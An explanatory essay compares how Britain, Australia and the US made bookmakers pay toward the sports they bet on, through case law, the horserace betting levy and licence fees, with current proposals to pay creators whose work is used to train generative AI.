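# Paying creators for AI training: what betting law did for sport, and what is proposed for AI

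## Why bookmakers and AI developers can earn from work they do not pay for

Companies that build generative AI, meaning software that produces text, pictures, music or video on request, train it on very large collections of existing work. Many of the writers, musicians, photographers and publishers behind that work want payment for its use. Governments, courts and the industries involved are arguing over whether developers should pay, how much, and to whom. Sport had a similar dispute earlier. Bookmakers take bets on races and matches that racecourses, horse owners, clubs and leagues pay to stage, and several countries eventually required bookmakers by law to contribute to the cost. That history is long and well documented, which makes it useful to anyone designing a payment scheme for creators. But it is only an analogy, and how far it holds depends on how each business makes money and what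 it takes from others to do so.

### How a bet makes money

Suppose bettors stake a total of £100 on a horse race and the bookmaker pays £90 to the winners. Turnover, the total amount staked, is £100. Gross profit, the stakes minus the winnings, is £10. The bookmaker still has to cover wages, rent, tax and any payment to racing out of that £10. The British industry calls gross profit "gross gambling yield", which SBC News (2025), a trade outlet, defines as the amount betting companies keep after winnings but before other operating costs.

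A bookmaker earns this margin by offering odds slightly less generous than the horses' real chances would justify. It can lose on a single race, but over many races it pays out less than it takes in stakes. A totalisator pools all the stakes, removes a percentage and shares the rest among the winning bets. A betting exchange matches bettors who think a horse will win with bettors who think it will not, and charges a commission. British law therefore needs more than one measure of income. The 2017 *Amendments to enactments relating to the Horserace Betting Levy* define a bookmaker's profits as stake money plus any other amounts from the bets, minus winnings paid, and treat an exchange's commission separately. They also count the waived stake on a "free" bet as if the customer had paid it, so that a promotion does not reduce the calculated profits.

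Bookmakers' margins on real races are thin. Turnover on British horseracing was £8.73 billion in 2023-24 and gross profit was £771 million, or just under 9p in the pound, according to the Racing Post's *The three key takeouts from betting statistics*. Margins also vary considerably between operators. In Australia, the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, reported in its *Gambling Inquiry Report* (2010) that totalisators kept between 14.5 and 25 per cent of stakes, while corporate bookmakers trading by phone and internet kept about 6 per cent. A charge of 1 per cent of turnover would take about a sixth of such a bookmaker's gross profit and 7 per cent or less of a totalisator's, whereas a charge on gross profit would take the same proportion from both.

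### What a bookmaker needs from a race

To accept a bet, a bookmaker needs to know that the race will happen and which horses will run. SCL's *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases* reports that the British bookmaker William Hill used the racing authority's data to show the venue, date, time and name of the race and the horses running on its website. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the compilation that bookmakers receive the day before a race as information "without which bets could not be placed". The bookmaker also needs the result to settle the bets, but it does not need to own a horse, employ a jockey or attend the race.

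Other people do the work behind those few facts. The English Court of Appeal's judgment in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005) describes how the Board, then the sport's governing authority, made the list of runners. Owners telephoned to enter their horses, staff typed in the entries, colleagues checked them against recordings of the calls, and a computer tested whether each horse was eligible. Owners then confirmed that they meant to run. If too many did, the Board split the race or eliminated horses under fixed rules. It normally published the final list by about noon on the day before the race. In 2000 it handled 175,000 entries for 7,800 races at 59 courses. The database behind the lists cost about £4 million a year and occupied about 80 employees. Besides this administration, owners, trainers and racecourses had to pay for the horses and tracks.

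Once newspapers publish the list, anyone can use it. A racecourse can charge spectators at the gate and sell broadcast rights, and the Productivity Commission saw no need for special rules to protect either source of income. It is much harder for a racecourse to stop two strangers, or a bookmaker and its customers, from betting on the result.

### Where an AI system uses creators' work

AI developers copy the work itself, not just facts about it, before any model exists. PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate* describes how they collect and prepare training data by downloading works, converting them to other formats and assembling them into datasets. Each step produces further copies.

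The next step is training, which the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 study, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, explains for language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software breaks a text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The software then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. In the Office's example, a line from *Pride and Prejudice*, training raises the probability of "people" after "there are few". The process repeats over an enormous number of passages.

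Training an AI model produces a set of weights, not a library of books. The International Center for Law & Economics relies heavily on this point in *ICLE Comments to the UK Intellectual Property Office Copyright and AI Consultation* to argue against restrictions on training, since copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and not the idea itself. But models do not always separate the two. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, notes the Office's evidence that some models can output passages identical or very close to works in their training data.

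A finished system may use works again each time somebody asks it a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents and the model composes an answer from them. BananaIP's *Generative AI Training and Copyright* lists this among the stages that the Office examined separately. The documents may include a news story published that morning, long after training ended. A payment scheme could count this use more easily than use in training, because a developer can log every page the system fetches, but no comparable log connects a sentence in an answer to the books the model learned from.

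Customers pay for the output. It may reproduce part of a work, or it may copy nothing recognisable and still serve the purpose for which the customer would otherwise have bought the work.

AI developers train on far more works than there are races in a racing calendar. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion told the Copyright Office that they had pre-trained it on a filtered subset of two billion captioned images. Rightsify, a music company, estimated that a rudimentary music model might need only 1,000 songs, but that a commercially viable one would need at least a million. The Office considers it an open question how much data a developer needs and how much each addition improves the model.

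### When free riding does harm

Any number of people can bet on the same race, and a novel remains just as available to readers after it is used to train an AI model. Economists call such goods non-rival. A non-rival good is also a public good if it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. Public goods invite free riding, which means earning from something others paid to produce without contributing to its cost. Lawmakers face a trade-off because an extra use costs the producer nothing: a charge may needlessly exclude some users, but without one, others bear the whole cost of production.

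Free riding is common and often harmless. The Productivity Commission gives the example of a passer-by who admires the roses in front of a private house; the owner grows them anyway. The Commission also sees little difficulty where a good has few users who can easily deal with one another, because each has a strong reason to help pay for something it would miss. When there are many users, one user's contribution makes so little difference to the total supply that each does better by withholding it, even as the supply declines. The Commission expected that, for this reason, an unregulated betting market would leave racing seriously underfunded and bettors and bookmakers worse off too.

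Competition makes the problem worse, because a business that avoids a cost its rivals pay can offer customers better terms. In the 1950s, illegal off-course bookmakers in Australia paid racing nothing and took trade from the on-course bookmakers who did pay. A system of voluntary contributions therefore tends to put contributors at a disadvantage.

The main economic disagreement about paying creators for AI training is whether payment would lead to more new work. Opponents of payment point out that the books and songs already in the training sets were made in the hope of ordinary sales, before anyone anticipated this use. They argue that a fee now would cost developers money and give rightsholders (the copyright owners, often publishers or record labels rather than the creators) a windfall, without producing any additional work. *Demystifying licensing debates* (Padilla and Prasad, 2025),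 an article for the consultancy Compass Lexecon, replies that prices today determine how much work is supplied in the future. Developers will want new material, and if AI output reduces the sales that paid for the old material, those sales may no longer be enough to pay for the new.

The windfall argument is sound for works that already exist, since no payment made now can affect whether somebody wrote a book in 1990. It is much weaker for future works, because the effect of payment depends on the creator. A government office that publishes statistics as part of its duties will probably continue without payment, but a specialist website that depends on visits from readers may not. Padilla and Prasad's reasoning shows why payment could affect supply, but it does not measure how many works would go unmade without it.

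Proof of harm would not determine the size of the payment either. Padilla and Prasad accept that incentives can be too strong as well as too weak. The Productivity Commission said of racing that an industry exists to serve consumers and the community, "not for its own sake". It added that a smaller racing industry might suit bettors if they would rather have better odds than more races.

### Four legal tools

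An exclusive right, such as copyright, lets its owner refuse permission to use a work, although courts are still working out how far copyright reaches AI training. The power to refuse matters even to an owner who intends to agree, because it affects the price. Padilla and Prasad observe that a developer who already has the benefit of a work during negotiations has every reason to pay as little as possible. But the power to refuse can also push the price too high when the user has no alternative. Once phone makers have built their products around a technical standard, they cannot do without the patents that cover it, and a patent owner free to refuse could demand more than the invention is worth to them. Owners of such patents therefore typically have to offer licences on fair and reasonable terms.

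A statutory licence lets anyone who pays a set price use a work, whether or not the rightsholder agrees. Developers would no longer have to find and bargain with every owner, but somebody would have to set the price with little market evidence. Padilla and Prasad see no case for compulsory licensing in AI because developers can turn to other material, and the largest developers already have strong bargaining positions. They expect small owners who would struggle to negotiate alone to pool their rights voluntarily. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that pooling would cover enough work, since much of what developers collect from the internet belongs to people outside any such scheme. It would prefer to leave training largely free and give creators stronger claims against outputs that resemble their work.

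A levy does not depend on permission. The law charges a class of businesses, and the proceeds go to a named purpose. In British racing, bookmakers pay the HBLB 10 per cent of their profits on the sport above £500,000, according to its *Bookmaker Levy* page. Nobody has to prove ownership of a race or a list of runners, but the beneficiaries cannot stop a bet, and they depend on the statute and on whoever spends the fund.

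Creators can sell through voluntary contracts without a new law if they have something a buyer needs. Often that is permission under an exclusive right, but it can be just access to the material. The British Horseracing Board was earning about £1.2 million a year from fees for information in its database at the time of the William Hill case, though anybody could read the runners in a newspaper. A publisher with a paywall can similarly sell access, as can the owner of an archive that nobody else has digitised. The Copyright Office would let voluntary licensing of training data develop without government intervention for now, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*, though the Office recognises the practical and financial obstacles.

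### Two differences between a race and a training set

A race has one organiser. In the William Hill case, Lord Justice Jacob stressed that only the Board could issue the official list of runners, and that nobody else could produce it by going through the same steps. A bookmaker who wants to pay for British racing therefore has an obvious body to pay. The sport had some 9,000 active owners and 1,000 trainers in 2000, so dividing the money still causes arguments, but racing already had institutions and prize money for distributing it.

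A training set may contain work by millions of authors, many of whom no developer could identify. A developer can also easily do without any one of them. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of Roald Dahl, whose collected works are important to English writing but "a drop in the ocean" of English text, and so worth very little to a developer. The model learns from all the works together, though, so authors would have a great deal of bargaining power if they all refused at once. A single author who refuses has almost none, and no body represents all authors as the Board represented racing.

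The other difference between bookmakers and AI developers is how they affect demand for the work they use. The Productivity Commission judged that betting underpins most of the interest in racing, so a bookmaker that helps to fund races helps to sustain its own business. This shared interest has limits, because a betting company that also offers online casino games may not much mind which a customer chooses. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2025) put gross profit from online casino games in Great Britain at £5.0 billion in the year to March 2025, against £766.7 million from remote betting on horses.

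AI output can compete with the works used to train the model. A reader who gets an adequate summary may not open the article, and a business that generates background music may not license a recording. This loss of sales, called displacement, will differ greatly between uses. Using a model to sort an accountant's invoices, for example, does not reduce sales of the novels in its training data. Where displacement occurs, a creator needs compensation for lost sales as well as a contribution to the cost of making the work. Betting had no real equivalent. The illegal bookmakers of the 1950s took customers from bookmakers who paid racing, but they still needed the races to run.

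## Claiming ownership of the event: the route that mostly failed for sport

If a racecourse owned its races as an author owns the copyright in a novel, it could charge anyone who wanted to make money from them, including bookmakers. Since the 1930s, sports organisers have argued in court that they own the spectacle, the popularity of their games, lists of runners and fixtures, and live scores. Judges usually accepted that the organisers had spent heavily and that others were profiting. They still refused to order payment, because neither fact creates a property right.

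### The tower beside the racecourse

Victoria Park, a racecourse in Sydney, held about thirteen meetings a year behind a wooden fence, most of it eleven feet high. George Taylor, who owned a cottage across the road, let the radio station 2UW use a platform about sixteen feet high on his front lawn for £1 a time. From there the commentator Cyril Angles watched the races, read the starting positions off the course's notice boards and described both live on air. The racecourse company sued to stop the broadcasts.

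The company lost customers to the broadcasts. According to the High Court of Australia's *Victoria Park Racing and Recreation Grounds Company Limited v Taylor* (1937), the trial judge found that some people who would have paid at the gate now listened at home or in a pub. They seemed to care much more about betting than about horses. Creators fear losing customers to AI in the same way.

The company lost by three judges to two. Chief Justice Latham held that the station had not interfered with the company's use of its land, since nobody at the course could tell that a broadcast was under way. He said that offering a competing entertainment was not a legal wrong, and that the company could build a higher fence if it did not want outsiders looking in. The company also argued that its spending had created a "quasi-property" in the spectacle. Latham answered that nobody can own a spectacle in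 the ordinary sense of the word. He found the argument circular, because the company's interest could be called property only if some rule already stopped other people from describing what they saw, and the company had not found one.

Latham rejected the copyright claim just as briefly. The company had posted the winning horses' numbers on a board for a few minutes. He reasoned that if those numbers were a literary work, nobody in Australia could reproduce them until fifty years after their author's death.

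Justice Dixon's reasoning has the widest application. He explained that courts in the British tradition had only ever protected particular kinds of valuable thing, such as inventions, trade marks, designs and copyright works, each under its own rules. A claim has to fall within one of those categories, however much skill, money or labour the claimant has invested. Dixon contrasted this with *International News Service v Associated Press*, a 1918 case in which the US Supreme Court stopped one news agency from taking a rival's news, and he preferred the dissent in that case.

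Justice Evatt, one of the two judges who would have stopped the broadcasts, made the organisers' case about as well as anyone has. He said that in ordinary competition each business sells the results of its own work. A new school may lawfully take pupils from an old one, but it would be different if the new school listened in on the old one's lessons and repeated them. The radio station, he said, was "contributing nothing and taking everything". He also dismissed the advice about the fence. The station would probably have responded by building a taller tower.

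The majority did not say that the company should have no remedy. Latham observed that the government could use the conditions of broadcasting licences to ban race broadcasts or require the organiser's consent, but had not done so. In January 1938 the Privy Council in London refused the company leave to appeal, as the United Press Association's *No Injunction* reported.

### A lottery on somebody else's football

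In 1976 Delaware launched a lottery called Scoreboard, in which entrants predicted the results of National Football League (NFL) games. The league and its 28 clubs asked a federal court to stop the lottery and transfer the proceeds to the league's charity. They proved that they had spent large sums building the league, and Delaware admitted choosing the NFL because a less popular sport would have brought in less money.

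In *NFL v Governor of Delaware* (1977), the District Court nevertheless rejected the claim that the state had misappropriated the league's property. Judge Stapleton began by noting that the lottery used the schedule of games and the final scores. The league had already published both and expected no further earnings from publishing them. In the 1918 news case, by contrast, the protection lasted only while the news had commercial value to the agency that gathered it.

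The league then defined its product more broadly, as all the public interest it had built. Stapleton thought this definition would cover too many other businesses. Charter bus companies profit from taking fans to the stadium, popcorn sellers profit from the crowd, and other firms make seat covers for General Motors cars. The NFL itself had grown by drawing on an interest in football that the colleges had created. Delaware was offering another service to people who already followed the game, and the judge could see no principle that would require the lottery to pay the league but not the popcorn seller.

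Stapleton also looked for harm and found none. Illegal betting on the NFL had gone on for years, and legal sports betting in Nevada, mostly on football, had reached $26 million in the last quarter of 1975, all without visible damage to the league's reputation. In a survey the league produced, half the respondents expected state-run betting to hurt that reputation. Stapleton gave the survey little weight, partly because respondents had to guess what others would think. Nor were the lottery's proceeds income that the league would otherwise have earned. Victoria Park, by contrast, had lost paying customers, but its claim still failed.

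The league did win a disclaimer. In another part of the survey, 19 per cent of Delaware residents believed that the teams had authorised the betting or were running it, so Stapleton ordered the state to print a clear disclaimer on tickets and advertising. He also struck down one version of the game because its fixed payouts broke Delaware's lottery law, a ground unrelated to who owned football. The lottery was not a success, according to Delaware Lawyer (2023).

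### A European right that seemed to reward investment

A 1996 European directive created a "database right", separate from copyright, for anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents. Sports bodies had databases, so they could now try to claim a property right based on investment.

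The British Horseracing Board had a large database. Besides the lists of runners, it held details of more than a million horses, and staff made about 800,000 additions or changes a year. Fees from users of the data covered less than a third of its running costs. When William Hill began showing runners on its betting website, the Board sued for infringement of the new database right. William Hill had taken the information from newspapers and from a subscription service that got it from the Board.

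The Board appeared to be winning for more than three years. An English High Court judge ruled for it in February 2001. The Court of Appeal was inclined to agree but first asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. In June 2004 that court's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, also found infringement, as EDRi's *ECJ* (2004) reports.

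The judges disagreed in November. *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), the European Court of Justice's press summary of the ruling and of three football cases decided with it, explains that investment in "obtaining" data means the resources spent on finding and collecting existing material, not those spent on creating it. A firm that gathered old race results from dozens of local archives would be obtaining data, but the Board was creating data when it settled the date, time and place of a race and the horses running in it.

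The Board's spending on checks did not support its claim either. Its staff verified the identity of owners and horses before adding a name to the list, so the court treated those checks as part of making the list. As a result, none of the money the Board had spent on the information William Hill wanted counted toward its claim.

The court tied this to the purpose of the directive, which was to encourage systems for storing and processing existing information. There is also an economic case for the distinction. A racing authority has to decide which horses will run whether or not anyone pays for the list, so it hardly needs an extra reward to produce one. EDRi, a European digital rights group, called such collections "spin-off" databases. The weakness of this argument, from racing's side, is that the list was never the main expense. Racing authorities wanted bookmakers to help pay for horses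 and courses, and the list happened to be the one thing every bookmaker had to use.

Two parts of the ruling were more favourable to database owners. The court accepted that the Board's database as a whole qualified for protection. It also held that an owner who opens a database to the public keeps the right to object to copying. But William Hill used only a tiny part of the Board's database, and even its daily copying could never reconstruct the whole.

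### The "stamp of authority"

The case returned to London in 2005, and each side claimed to have won. The Board's barrister, Peter Prescott, argued that the European judges had misunderstood the facts. He said the Board collected information that already existed, owners' intentions, rather than inventing runners, and then applied fixed rules that required no creative choice. Fewer than 1 per cent of horses failed the first eligibility check. Prescott compared the list to a directory of plumbers in Ealing. Its compiler must decide who counts as a plumber and where Ealing ends, but is still only gathering facts about existing people.

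The Court of Appeal rejected this. Lord Justice Jacob accepted that the process might begin with gathering information, but he looked at the list that the Board finally published. The Board's "stamp of authority" distinguished that list from everything earlier, because it turned information about what owners wanted into a new, official list of the horses accepted for the race.

Lord Justice Pill had difficulty with the European Court's use of the word "create" and doubted that it was consistent. Lord Justice Clarke acknowledged that in 2001 he had thought the Board was right, and he changed his mind only because of the European ruling.

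The outcome is strange if property is meant to reward contribution. The Board was indispensable because only it could issue the list, but the list fell outside the right for the same reason. A company that collected facts from other people would have had a better claim.

### Football fixtures, twice

The court applied the same reasoning in the three football cases of 2004. Fixtures Marketing licensed the English and Scottish fixture lists abroad, covering about 2,000 matches a season. Pools operators in Finland, Sweden and Greece used the lists without a licence. The leagues had set the dates themselves, so they did not need to find them and had very little need to check them. The court therefore found no separate investment for the database right to protect.

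The leagues then tried copyright. SCL's *Football Dataco* (2012) describes how their licensing company, Football Dataco, sold the fixture lists to news and betting businesses. Professional clubs shared the fees, according to FourFourTwo's *EU court favours Yahoo! in fixture lists battle*. Football Dataco sued several businesses that would not pay, including Yahoo and the bookmaker Stan James.

This time the claimants could show skill. The European Court of Justice's *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012) describes how the leagues made a fixture list. No club could have three home or three away matches in a row, or play four of any five consecutive matches at home. Clubs also sent in about 200 requests a season, for instance to avoid playing at home on the same day as a neighbour. A specialist fitted the matches into a grid using a computer program, then reviewed the result with league staff, a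 working party and the police. This review produced 56 changes in the 2008-09 season. The English trial judge found that the work took judgment throughout, unlike compiling a telephone directory, and held that copyright protected the lists.

The European judges instead asked whether the author had made free and creative choices in selecting or arranging the data, which is the test for copyright in a database. The work of fixing who plays whom, and when, goes into creating the data, so it is irrelevant to that test. Labour and skill in assembling the database do not count either, unless they show some originality. In the commentary *Football Dataco*, Derclaye, a specialist in intellectual property law, identifies this last point as the crux of the judgment. The court left the final decision to the English judges, but told them that the procedures they had described were not enough by themselves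 for copyright. It also held that, apart from a transitional rule for older databases, EU countries could not offer database copyright on easier terms.

### What the ruling did to racing's finances

The William Hill case concerned one website, but British racing's funding was also at stake. The government wanted to stop managing a sport's commercial affairs. *Horserace betting*, part of the official notes to the Horserace Betting and Olympic Lottery Act 2004, records that in March 2000 the Home Secretary announced that the government would abolish the levy bookmakers paid to racing. The law firm CMS describes the replacement plan, under which bookmakers would pay a licence fee for data, mainly the names of runners and riders.

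By the time of the European ruling, the levy was due to end in September 2006. Horse & Hound's *Racing's revenues called into question* put the value of the data business at an estimated £100 million a year, more than eighty times the fee income the Board had reported in the William Hill litigation. Nearly all of that depended on bookmakers needing permission to use the data, because they had little reason to pay so much if they could take the list of runners from a newspaper.

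Reactions within racing differed. Greg Nichols, chief executive of the British Horseracing Board, said its objectives remained achievable, existing contracts were still valid, and gathering and verifying data was exactly what the Board did. The Court of Appeal rejected that last point eight months later. Stephen Crown of the Racehorse Owners Association wanted to extend the levy, calling it "a safe pair of hands". In *BHB commissions independent review of racing’s future funding mechanism from betting*, the Board announced an inquiry under Lord Donoughue, which had to find an enforceable way of collecting from domestic and overseas operators. The levy survived the plan to abolish it, and ministers were still reporting its yield to the UK Parliament in March 2026.

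The Board still had some power to charge, because it remained the only source of prompt, official data. Attheraces, a company that relayed races to bookmakers, complained that the Board was abusing this position in the price it demanded. The case summary *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd* lists a 2005 High Court judgment that found an abuse of a dominant position and a 2007 Court of Appeal judgment that reversed that finding. So the Board could bargain with customers who wanted data directly from it, even though it had no database right in the runners, but it could not charge a bookmaker who was content to get them from a newspaper.

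### The American leagues ask for a share

The large American leagues spent years trying to keep sports betting illegal. Four of them and the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs college sport, sued the governor of New Jersey when the state tried to allow betting. In *Inevitable*, Kaburakis, Rodenberg and Holden (2015) argued that the dispute was really about control of events, data, marketing and future revenue. The leagues' later conduct fits that reading. By the time the Supreme Court left each state free to legalise betting in 2018, the National Basketball Association (NBA) and Major League Baseball were already asking for payment.

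The NBA first proposed a fee of 1 per cent of all stakes. The leagues called this an "integrity fee" because legal betting would require them to spend more to guard against match-fixing, but that expense was not their only argument. Legal Sports Report's *Are Sports Betting Companies Catching A Free Ride From Leagues?* quotes Adam Silver, the NBA commissioner, comparing the league to a musician who earns a royalty when someone plays a song. Rob Manfred, the baseball commissioner, said the leagues paid for the product and betting operators were "free-riding" on it.

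Bookmakers replied that 1 per cent of stakes would take a large share of their thin margins. They also said that they already had a strong incentive to detect fixed matches, because these cost them money, and that legal betting would bring the leagues larger audiences.

Legal Sports Report, a trade publication, attacked the comparison with music. Copyright covers a song and the broadcast of a game, but not the game itself. The NBA had already lost a case on almost this point. In 1996 it sued Motorola and the data company STATS over SportsTrax, a pager that showed scores from games in progress with a delay of two or three minutes. The NBA relied on the 1918 news case. To win, it had to show, among other things, that the defendants were free riding on its efforts and that this would seriously threaten the existence or quality of its product. The appeal court found no free riding, because the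 defendants had paid to collect the scores themselves.

That use of the term is narrower than Manfred's. SportsTrax earned money from games that the NBA had paid to stage, but the court asked who had paid to gather the scores. Legal Sports Report pointed out that the commissioners were asking state legislatures for something judges had declined to give them. That is a fair description but a weak objection, because legislatures can create rights that courts will not, as Britain had done with its levy and Australian states with their race field fees.

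The leagues' main difficulty was showing that they needed the money. Unlike racing, the NBA and Major League Baseball did not depend on betting, and had grown rich on tickets and television while most of the country prohibited it. It was hard to argue that they would stage fewer or worse games without 1 per cent of the stakes.

The states that legalised betting over the next few years did not enact the fee, but several gave the leagues a smaller benefit. Laws passed in Tennessee, Illinois and Michigan in 2019 required bookmakers to use official league data for bets placed during a game, unless the league did not offer it on commercially reasonable terms. Bookmakers could still use any reliable source for bets on the final result.

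Other bookmakers bought official data even though no law required it. MGM Resorts, a casino company, signed a contract with the NBA in July 2018 that covered data and the league's branding. Speed explains much of the demand. A bookmaker offering odds during a game will lose money to any customer who learns of a basket before it does, so a feed with SportsTrax's delay would be useless. The leagues control access to the arena and can supply the fastest feed, which they can sell even though nobody owns the score.

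### Effort and existing rights

Investing in an event did not by itself give its organiser a right to charge the people who profited from it. Organisers got paid when they also had control over entry, a feed that customers wanted, a contract, or a statute. Proving lost sales was not enough, as Victoria Park found, and neither was proving that the other side had deliberately traded on the organiser's success.

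Creators start from a better position than sports bodies did. Copyright is one of the recognised categories that Dixon had in mind, and a novel is full of the free choices that a fixture list lacks. A novelist who objects to the copying of a book for AI training therefore relies on an existing right, and the dispute is over how far it extends. The sports cases, and Stapleton's popcorn seller in particular, count against the broader claim that a developer owes money simply because its product would be worth less without other people's work.

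The comparison is closest when a work's value lies in its facts. Latham remarked that the first person to announce that a man fell off a bus cannot stop others from repeating it. A newspaper may spend a year uncovering a fraud, and copyright will protect the wording of its article. If an AI system's answer reports the fraud in different words, the newspaper's complaint about that answer is much like the Board's complaint about the runners.

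## Making bookmakers pay by statute: the levy and the licence fee

Legislatures can require a payment that judges will not order. Britain has done so since 1961 with a levy on bookmakers, which funds racing but gives it no power to stop them taking bets. New South Wales uses a licence instead. Since 2008, bookmakers have needed the racing authorities' permission to publish the runners in the state's races, and publishing without it is an offence. The authorities charge a fee for permission. The British levy is now a percentage of gross profit and the New South Wales fee a percentage of turnover, a difference that can matter much more than the rate to a business with thin margins.

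### Annual bargaining in Britain

The levy was part of a package that also allowed bookmakers to open betting shops. Elystan Morgan, a junior Home Office minister, told Parliament that bookmakers had a selfish reason as well as an obligation to keep racing solvent, because they got most of their business from it (Hansard, 1969). He said they accepted this principle and disputed only the amount of the levy and the method of assessing and collecting it.

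The law did not set the amount of the levy. Each year the Bookmakers' Committee proposed a scheme to the Horserace Betting Levy Board (HBLB), the public body that collected and spent the money. Racing's authorities held three seats on the Board, the Bookmakers' Committee and the Totalisator Board held one each, and the government appointed the chairman and two other independent members. If the Board rejected the proposal, the three government appointees imposed their own. They had to weigh racing's needs against the bookmakers' capacity to pay, but nobody could appeal against their decision.

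Collection relied heavily on the bookmakers' honesty. Each scheme divided bookmakers into categories, and each bookmaker declared its own category. The Board could not inspect the accounts, and could only refer a declaration it doubted to the Bookmakers' Committee. If a bookmaker did not pay, the Board could sue for the debt or ask the local magistrates not to renew the bookmaker's permit. Magistrates were reluctant to agree, because losing the permit would close the business for at least a year.

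The system raised about £17 million in six years, including the totalisator's share. But the two sides seldom agreed on the schemes, so the government's appointees had to impose most of them.

In 1968 the Board's chairman, Lord Wigg, and the two other independent members imposed a scheme based mainly on turnover instead of profit and announced that the total would rise from £2.3 million to £3.8 million the following year. They thought small bookmakers had been paying more than their fair share and wanted to move the burden to the large firms. Most of the large firms replied that a charge on turnover did not depend on what a bookmaker could afford, which the law required the Board to consider.

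Many bookmakers then stopped cooperating. About 3,500 of some 9,000 declarations were still missing at the end of 1968. The Board should have collected £2.3 million by the end of October but had received less than £1 million. Morgan had heard suggestions that the Bookmakers' Committee would go further the next year and place every defaulter in the category that paid nothing.

Morgan blamed the design of the system more than the people in it. The same three appointees decided how much bookmakers owed and then helped to spend it, so he thought bookmakers would always suspect them of favouring racing. He also believed a charge that resembled a tax should be set by someone answerable to Parliament. The *Horserace Betting Levy Act 1969* therefore transferred the decision on disputed schemes to the Secretary of State. Morgan's bill also took the assessment of defaulters away from the Bookmakers'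 Committee and required magistrates to refuse to renew a permit after a second default in five years if the Board objected.

John Temple, speaking for the opposition, complained that the bill dropped the duty to consider bookmakers' capacity to pay. Morgan answered that nobody had ever tested the phrase and that it might be impossible to define. He was right, but even a vague test gives bookmakers a basis for argument, and without it they had to trust the minister's judgment. Temple also asked why two organisations should collect from the same bets, since the Treasury already taxed betting turnover. An independent committee under Sir Henry Benson had recommended combining the levy with that tax.

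The annual negotiation continued for almost another fifty years. Bookmakers and racing bargained intensely over the rate, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of Pinsent Masons. When they could not agree, the Secretary of State had to decide, as in 2011, 2015 and 2016.

### Bookmakers outside the law's reach

By then the levy was missing much of the market. DCMS, the government department responsible for gambling, explained why in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Horserace Betting Levy Regulations 2017* (2017). The law probably did not apply to bookmakers based outside Great Britain, and all the major operators in the British market had moved offshore. The Court of Appeal had also confirmed in 2013 that the levy did not apply to betting exchanges, because they did not meet the legal definition of a bookmaker.

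The government first tried to arrange voluntary payments. Some exchanges and offshore bookmakers contributed, but a decade of attempts produced no satisfactory arrangement. The levy's annual income more than halved between 2007-08 and 2015-16.

Ministers held three public consultations in 2014 and 2015. In the last, they asked about replacing the levy with a "horserace betting right". Most respondents from the betting industry argued that no statutory levy was necessary, but preferred a reformed levy to the new right. The racing industry mainly wanted offshore operators to pay a fair share. The government chose a wider levy because it would achieve that without creating a new right.

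European law determined much of the new design. The levy counted as state aid, meaning public support for a particular industry. The European Commission had never assessed it because it predated Britain's membership of the European Economic Community, but extending it to offshore firms required the Commission's approval. The Commission had approved a similar French levy on horserace betting in 2013. DCMS concluded from that decision that the rate had to be fixed and transparent, that the charge could not exceed the shared interest of racing and betting in staging British races, and that the scheme could not discriminate between operators. The need for approval was part of the reason Britain adopted a fixed rate after more than half a century of annual disputes.

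The new levy took effect on 25 April 2017. The British Horseracing Authority's *Central funding of British racing moves into new era* (2017) records that racing welcomed it. The Commission was satisfied that the levy treated operators equally and that its exemption for small businesses would help new ones enter the market.

### How the British levy works now

To count, a bet must be on a race in Great Britain and made by a customer who is in Great Britain at the time. The bookmaker's location no longer matters. A bet made by a customer in Leeds with a Gibraltar bookmaker counts if the race is at York, but not if it is in Ireland.

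The rate and formula are in the part of the Betting, Gaming and Lotteries Act 1963 headed *Contributions for benefit of horse racing by bookmakers and Totalisator Board*. An operator owes

levy = 10% × (S + A − W + C − £500,000)

where S is the stakes on qualifying bets during the year, A is any other money the bookmaker receives from those bets, W is the winnings it pays out, and C is any commission it charges as a betting exchange. If the amount in brackets is negative, the operator owes nothing. A bookmaker with a gross profit of £2 million on British racing pays £150,000, or 7.5 per cent of the profit. One with £20 million pays £1.95 million, or 9.75 per cent. Companies in the same group share one £500,000 allowance, so a large firm cannot reduce its bill by splitting into subsidiaries.

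DCMS expected this allowance to exempt most small and medium-sized operators from the levy at a cost of less than 5 per cent of the total income. The allowance replaced several special arrangements. Before 2017 the main rate was 10.75 per cent of gross profit, but bookmakers at racecourses paid a flat fee and spread betting firms paid 2.5 per cent.

Officials chose the 10 per cent rate after considering market statistics, consultation responses, an independent report on racing's costs and income, and what bookmakers already paid racing for media rights and through other commercial deals. They estimated that the rate would have raised between £72 million and £84 million in the 2015-16 market. The memorandum lists this evidence but does not show how officials calculated 10 per cent from it. Racing supported the reform. The betting industry said that the rate was too high and did not account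 for its commercial payments, although DCMS said it had considered them. The department also argued that a share of profits would always be affordable, because the payment rises and falls with what each operator earns from racing. Bookmakers' capacity to pay, previously a matter for negotiation, was thus built into the formula.

The Board can now demand the information it needs instead of relying on what bookmakers choose to declare. After the end of the year, it sends each operator an assessment. If the operator doesn't appeal to a tribunal within 28 days, the amount becomes a debt. The Board can also pursue non-payers through their gambling licences, which offshore operators also need to serve British customers.

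Levy money must serve at least one of three purposes: improving breeds of horses, advancing veterinary science or education, and improving horse racing. The Board gets no government grant or lottery funding, according to HBLB's *Background and Statutory Responsibilities*. Under the Act, the Secretary of State appoints the Board's chairman and two other members, none of whom may have racing interests that might impair their impartiality. The Jockey Club appoints three members, and two betting trade bodies jointly appoint one. The Secretary of State must approve the Board's spending schemes. No owner, trainer or racecourse has a right under the Act to a particular share, so people who help to produce a race get levy money only if a scheme provides for it.

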